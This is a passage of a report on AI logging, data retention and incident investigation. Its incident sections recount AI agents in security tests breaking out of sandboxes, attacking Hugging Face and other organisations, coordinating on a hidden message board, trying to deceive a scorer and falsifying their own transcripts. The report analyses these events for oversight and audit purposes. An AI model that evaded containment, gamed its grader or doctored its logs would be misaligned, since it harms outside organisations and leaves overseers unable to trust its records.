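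Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the outside teams' results, and they couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume attackers stronger than those who seem most practical today. That seems right for data Anthropic has published, because it can't recall every copy if attacks improve.

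### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train AI models. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, and argued that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of them. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it.

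OpenAI filed a formal objection to the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations on 3 June (OpenAI, 2025). The press report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* says the company argued that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District judge Sidney Stein replied that OpenAI's own user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. He upheld the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). TechRound reports that the duty to preserve new conversations lasted until 26 September 2025, after which OpenAI could go back to deleting them.

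The two sides then argued over how many of the stored logs OpenAI should hand over. The Times asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI later claimed that 99.99% of the requested conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant.

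OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. The magistrate judge rejected this proposal, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) adds that he thought she had given enough weight to users' privacy.

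OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have let the defendant choose the evidence. A search for a newspaper's name would also miss a reply that copied an article without naming the source. A neutral expert could perhaps have run the search instead. Removing names and account details protects people only partly, because someone who describes their illness, job and home town may still be recognisable.

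In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off deciding whether to penalise the company. Old records like these can be irreplaceable, because testing ChatGPT now, with the filter in place, would not show how often it reproduced articles in the past.

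*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Duane Morris, 2025) predicts that other courts will take a similar approach, and describes both a risk of sweeping demands and a chance to negotiate narrower ones. For users, the main consequence is that the deletion period in a company's terms isn't guaranteed. A log that an operator keeps to fix faults can later become evidence in a dispute unrelated to the people whose data it contains.

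### Keeping less

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider processes each request but doesn't store the text or the reply afterwards. Nobody can then steal that text from the provider or obtain it in a lawsuit, although a court can order a company to keep what it would have deleted, as in the order against OpenAI.

If the lender signed a zero-retention contract for its agent's language model, only the lender could keep the content. If its own log omitted the prompt containing the applicant's income, the provider would have no copy. The provider also can't detect misuse that builds up over many conversations. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio even when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A provider can still check each request while processing it, but it can't search past requests for a newly discovered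 kind of attack.

A less drastic approach is data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The lender's agent may need an applicant's income and debts, but not the pharmacy and political party named on her bank statement. The log could keep the figures and leave out the statement. But the security team needs the statement's full text to look for hidden instructions. One compromise is to keep the statement for 30 days under restricted access, then delete it and keep the figures.

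How long a log is kept matters because a thief who copies it gets everything in it. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would expose 60,000 if it kept records for six months and 1.2 million if it kept them for ten years. Encryption protects these records only if the thief doesn't also get the key, and staff who investigate complaints need some way to use that key.

Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the log's hash chain. The lender can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When it deletes the content, the hash stays and the chain remains valid. But hashing alone doesn't hide a monthly income, because there are so few plausible values. Someone with a copy of the log could hash every whole number up to 20,000 in a moment and see which one matches. The lender therefore has to append a long random number to each figure before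 hashing it, store that number with the content, and delete both together.

Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format for agents' logs that sets rules from the start, including who may read an entry and how long it is kept. This would be easier than adding the rules later, once several companies hold copies of the same conversation.

### Content or metadata only

Metadata is enough for many routine tasks. An operator can count failed tool calls, measure response times and see which model version was running without storing anything people wrote. A thief or a claimant in an unrelated lawsuit would get less from such a log. People may also speak more freely to a chatbot that doesn't keep what they tell it.

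But metadata isn't anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders work out who was using it. If a log shows that an employee opened a cancer-support chatbot at three in the morning every night for a week, someone reading it could probably guess what the conversations were about without seeing the text.

Most disputes about what a system did can't be settled without records of content. Metadata would not show the wrong income in the loan case, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues, models found the faulty step less often without the agents' inputs. The publishers' case against OpenAI depends partly on what ChatGPT wrote, so a record of only the times and accounts involved would have been little use to them.

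Logging reduces people's privacy less when the operator already holds the same information. A lender needs an applicant's income and debts for its loan file, so a log that repeats them exposes little more to a thief. The lender also has good reason to keep these records for as long as the applicant can dispute the decision. When someone talks to a chatbot about a divorce or an illness, the log may be the only written account of it, so keeping it can create a new risk. The chatbot's operator could keep metadata and delete the text after a few weeks, unless a detector raises an alarm or the user reports a problem.

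The shorter retention period also makes gradual harm harder to trace. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusion a little more each week, monitoring may not flag any single conversation, and by the time a relative asks what happened, the early conversations will have been deleted.

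## Reports of incidents reconstructed from logs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Neither company had intended this, and both reconstructed what had happened from their stored records.

### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

OpenAI's ExploitGym test gives each agent a program with a known flaw. To pass, the agent must exploit that flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in isolated environments and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, some reached both. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

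Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems from a separate episode, in which agents were attacking OpenAI itself. While investigating that episode, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service.

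On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

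Each company had records of only part of the attack. OpenAI could see that its agents held someone else's credentials, and Hugging Face could see that an intruder had used them. A server name, an account and two credentials appeared in both investigations. These linked the two companies' records, as a shared application number would link the lender's log to the scoring company's.

The discovery also depended on luck. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of its role much later. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, because it had the server's name.

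### Warnings that came before the attack

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using a similar message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

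On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They replaced the server and blocked the route the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, agents set up a new board on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

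Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The records showed the problem two weeks before the attack, but the people who read them did not consider it serious enough to stop the test. A more detailed log might not have changed their minds.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had kept the agents' reasoning, but before the incident it had focused this kind of monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents more than on research tests. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody did. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes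 that a severe alert is false.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

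METR established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It could follow individual agents as they handed out work, passed on notes and vetoed each other's plans. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

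METR declared several limits on its work. It had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had responded. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

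OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication, and it allowed no more than 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

### Transcripts that METR did not get at first

For its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

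METR was missing transcripts that OpenAI had. On 3 August it had proposed that OpenAI provide a broader set. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and the investigators continued with what they had. They received the larger set on their third visit, in mid-August, and only then learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first selection would have omitted one of the most important findings, although OpenAI already had the evidence for it.

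METR could detect the gap because it had an independent list of the messages to compare with the transcripts.

METR repeated its test on the full set with 100 messages. It traced 93 of them to the exact action and six more to the responsible agent, but could not trace the last one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a little optimistic, since one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%. The test also covers only messages on this board, and METR found that agents had communicated elsewhere too, though probably much less.

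Even the full transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and when an agent's environment reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

METR saw far fewer records from before the attack. It had one transcript from before 6 July and no messages from the earlier board, and it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing. Such records evidently survived, because OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, and it gives exact times for messages from May and June.

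### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, an early report in Fortune (2026) said that the agents carried out the attack to get solutions from Hugging Face's datasets that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, but METR believes the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could deceive it.

METR begins its argument with tasks that were impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days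 looking for ways to make it look as if they had obtained the flag legitimately.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. An investigator with only a log of actions would have seen hundreds of agents attack a company and would have had little chance of working out why. The messages and the reasoning text showed that the agents were trying to get around a check they wrongly believed existed.

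METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The categories overlap, so one agent can count towards several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
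| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For instance, an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had graded them.

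The order of events supports METR's reading better than these counts do. The agents already had a way to calculate the flags two days before the attack, so another copy of the answers would have been of limited use. This argument doesn't depend on whether the reasoning text faithfully explains why the agents acted, which is uncertain for any model. However, the hundreds of agents may not have shared one motive, and some joined with only a vague hope of finding something useful.

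The evidence is clearer on whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Agents that falsified their transcripts

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to alter them, and some partly succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls that did not happen as shown. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST".

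All the falsified calls that METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but notes that a sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. The agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success. METR thinks they probably didn't alter the message board, but can't rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored it.

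OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, whereas METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it read. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI was referring to different attempts. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

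A hash chain would not have revealed these falsifications, because the output was already false when it reached the log. A better safeguard would be to record tool calls from outside the environment the agent can modify and compare those records with the transcript.

METR's method of reading the transcripts added further uncertainty. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

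METR found no case of its analysts lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The logs were so extensive that people could check only a small part of what the analysts reported. METR also says it could not have done an investigation on this scale in the time available without the analysts.

### Breaches that Anthropic found in old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that the company found the incidents by reviewing test transcripts it already had. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.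 The earliest incident dated from April.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that six of them were involved in the three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept or read only a random 1% of the transcripts, there would have been about a 94% chance that the sample contained none of the six.

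The models had reached real systems from the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, or while interacting with that environment, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic also used the transcripts to compare how the models behaved when there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic sees a pattern of more advanced models responding more appropriately, but says it would need more tests to be confident. The comparison can't establish such a pattern, because it covers only three models in three different exercises.

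State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Without the transcripts, those two incidents might never have been discovered. This is equally strong evidence for keeping records and for searching them. Evidence of the earliest breach had existed since April, and Anthropic found it in about a day once it knew what to look for.

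### From event to disclosure

A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows that a developer can also take a long time to inform those affected. The access took place on 18 June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. These dates alone don't show which records led OpenAI to the discovery or why the government heard so late.

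The table compares the delays. Those for the Anthropic and Medicare cases are ranges because some dates are known only to the month.

| | Hugging Face | Earliest Anthropic incident | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | April | 18 June |
| Developer aware of its role | 20 July | 24 July at the latest | August |
| Affected organisation informed | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Event to awareness | 9 days | About 12 to 16 weeks | About 6 to 11 weeks |
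| Awareness to notification | Same day | 3 to 4 days | 10 to 40 days |

Of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face was by far the quickest to become known to the developer, probably because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it. Detection took much longer in the Anthropic case, where most of the victims had noticed nothing. Even a legal duty to investigate serious incidents has no effect until somebody knows that one has happened.

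These delays matter when deciding how long to keep logs. If companies had deleted transcripts after 30 days, investigators could still have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, but the records of Anthropic's April runs would have been gone almost two months before anyone looked at them. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would have been long enough in all three cases, though only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search when it did.

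### Incidents that nobody can count

These cases show that investigators can reconstruct complex events from logs, but not how often they succeed, because an incident that left no usable record is unlikely to become a published case. If ten incidents occurred and logs revealed only three of them, the public would read three reports of successful reconstruction and none of failure, just as it would if only three incidents had occurred.

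Anthropic's figure of six runs has the same limitation. It is based on what reviewers found in transcripts of runs where internet access was possible, so it can't include actions missing from those transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to do similar reviews, which would give a better idea of how common such incidents are, at least among companies that kept their transcripts.

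A more serious objection is that companies are reporting on themselves. OpenAI supplied METR's data, agreed on the questions with METR and reviewed the text. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. Several reassuring statements rest on OpenAI's word, including that the incident didn't affect customer data and that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour.

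This is a good reason to doubt such statements, but much of the account has other support. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed facts that harm its reputation, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and had little reason to invent them. METR tested whether its data was complete, said publicly when it wasn't, and disagreed with the common explanation of the agents' motive.

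Self-reporting is a greater problem for incidents that a company doesn't disclose. Outsiders can check a published account against a victim's records, but without one they may not know there is anything to check, especially if the victim noticed nothing. An outside investigator with access to a developer's transcripts could look for undisclosed incidents, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR has also called for investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

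## Surveys of what developers and operators record

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their incidents because they had stored their test transcripts. It is hard to find out how many other organisations keep such records. Researchers have asked experts about monitoring, scored what companies publish and scanned agents' code, but these surveys did not examine operators' logs.

### What experts told NIST

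Rao and colleagues, who distinguished the six purposes of monitoring, also collected experts' views on what makes monitoring difficult, at three workshops in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the third had 157 people. They report more than 250 participants in total, but these figures add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are nearly verbatim.

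The team also reviewed 87 research papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

Both groups of sources describe a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Such standards are hard to write because the right measurements depend on how a system is used. One attendee asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market. Another said that monitoring was harder to build into a shared platform because the applications on it had different metrics.

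Attendees had trouble seeing what happened outside their own systems, such as what suppliers' applications did with their data or which AI tools employees used on personal devices. If a loan officer pasted a credit file into a chatbot on her own phone, the lender would have no log of it. Even within one organisation, the parts of a system may run on different machines with separate logs that someone has to combine.

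Cost and staffing were further obstacles, especially where people have to review a system's work. Attendees found it difficult to hire experts or train existing staff, and one warned that organisations without enough expertise could become overconfident. Attendees also said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it, and that companies have little reason to report incidents.

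Operations and compliance received the least attention in both the workshops and the papers. Operations may have been neglected because software engineers already have good tools for tracking outages and response times. The gap in compliance is more worrying, because someone who disputes a refusal depends on compliance records. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

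These proportions show what people talked about, not how common each problem is, so they can't be used to estimate what share of operators have scattered logs. One attendee could contribute several statements. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people identified themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, describes the study's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views.

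The findings may also be out of date, because the literature review ended in June 2025. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### What model developers publish

Other surveys count the practices that companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications. A company earned one point for each of 100 kinds of information it disclosed adequately. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

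The table gives the results for the areas closest to record-keeping.

| Area | Examples of what companies could disclose | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Main public, licensed and synthetic sources | 31% | 3 |
| Data properties | Size, languages and subject areas | 15% | 8 |
| Usage data | Amount of use, rules for keeping and deleting data | 25% | 6 |
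| Post-deployment monitoring | Ways to report flaws, misuse and security incidents | 43% | 4 |

The score for data properties is low even though IBM disclosed everything in that area. The other 12 companies averaged about 8%, so an outside investigator would learn very little about what most of these models were trained on.

The score for monitoring is higher, but its seven indicators cover matters such as rewards for people who find flaws, protection for outside researchers and co-operation with governments. None measures whether the company records what its models do, so a company could earn all seven points without keeping any traces. In some cases, the index also awards a point to a developer that says it lacks certain information and names the organisation that holds it. An investigator then knows whom to ask, but a point doesn't always mean that the developer has the record.

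The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. They introduced 55 new indicators, made some of the old ones stricter and kept only nine unchanged, and they added companies that scored poorly. Still, some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to gather the information on the other six themselves.

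### What agents show their users

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with its reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed traces of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

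The researchers relied on documentation, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They marked 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact "None found", a label they kept separate from confirmed absence. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Many of the "None found" entries may therefore reflect gaps in the documentation rather than in the product.

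What users can see also differs from what the developer stores. A trace might disappear when the user closes the window, and an agent that shows no trace might still send a complete log to its developer. The index leaves out agents made for a single field, such as one built only to process loans.

Other organisations' logs can also show what an agent did, but only if those organisations can recognise agent traffic. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses for this purpose, while six make their traffic look like that of a person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If one of the disguised agents filled in a loan application, the visit would probably look human in the lender's web log.

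A further difficulty with business agents is that neither the company supplying the platform nor the customer configuring the agent can fully see what the other contributed. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze agents, which customers configure on HubSpot's platform.

### Security flaws as a sign of poor logging

Nian and colleagues cite a code scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings and classified 269 of them as critical. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

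*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which reads code and configuration files without running the agent. It looks for flaws such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. On the researchers' own test set, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. The 617 findings probably include false alarms too, since the scanner placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier.

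Nian and colleagues argue that an insecure agent is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. An attacker who can make a tool run any command might also be able to delete the log. If agents don't verify each other's identity, the log may attribute an action to the wrong agent. These flaws threaten existing records, but the scan doesn't show whether there were any. Even a perfectly secure tool could log nothing, and a scoring tool that accepts an income figure without checking it could still log the figure accurately.

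Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure security rather than auditability. They mention that a scan could test auditability more directly by flagging places where an agent calls a tool without writing a structured log entry. Counting those places would give much more information about logging than the 617 findings do. Six projects would still be too few to represent agents in general, particularly as some, such as MLAgentBench, are research software rather than commercial products.

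### What logging costs, and who pays for it

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities, retrieve their credit histories and flag compliance risks. In their view, it would be impractically expensive for the bank to keep and process a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. The bank also couldn't get some of the data, because other companies hold it and don't share it.

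They don't give a figure for this cost, but storage would be cheap for some operators. If each of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications produced a megabyte of text, about as much as a long novel, six months of logs would take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storage costs more for agents that work for days and write millions of tokens, but analysis is likely to be the larger expense, as METR's costly review of OpenAI's transcripts suggests. The lender could therefore keep complete logs and analyse them only after a complaint, although it would then miss problems that nobody complained about.

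Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They cite no survey for this, but it fits what attendees told Rao and colleagues about incentives. For example, a lender pays for its log, but much of the benefit goes to applicants who were wrongly refused, so a lender that considers only its own costs will probably record too little.

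Business customers may be able to get developers to disclose more. In the transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. Only four companies are in this group, and one, Amazon, scored only 39. But if the explanation is right, a lender could get better records from its supplier by requiring them in the contract.

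### What companies record but don't publish

Large developers evidently record much more than they disclose. OpenAI earned only one of the five points for usage data in the transparency index, yet it had tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations to hand over when a court ordered it to. It also gave METR transcripts of its agents' unedited reasoning. There is less evidence about smaller operators, but the workshop statements about scattered logs and missing expertise suggest that some may have little to disclose.

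Wan and colleagues offer several explanations for companies' silence. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from saying what they trained on. Information about computing power may help competitors, and publishing the results of risk tests could make it easier for injured customers to sue. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing logs.

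Some companies gave reasons for not taking part in the index. One didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers. The third reason is hard to accept because the three highest scorers all have that focus.

IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers. The largest developers may be less willing to do so, however. IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, and companies that have spent far more may have more to lose by revealing their methods.

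Most of these are reasons not to publish records, and they wouldn't prevent a company from showing the records to an auditor in confidence. The fear of lawsuits, however, can also discourage a company from making records at all.

Auditors with confidential access could measure record-keeping directly. They could visit a random sample of operators, choose a past decision at each one and ask for its trace.
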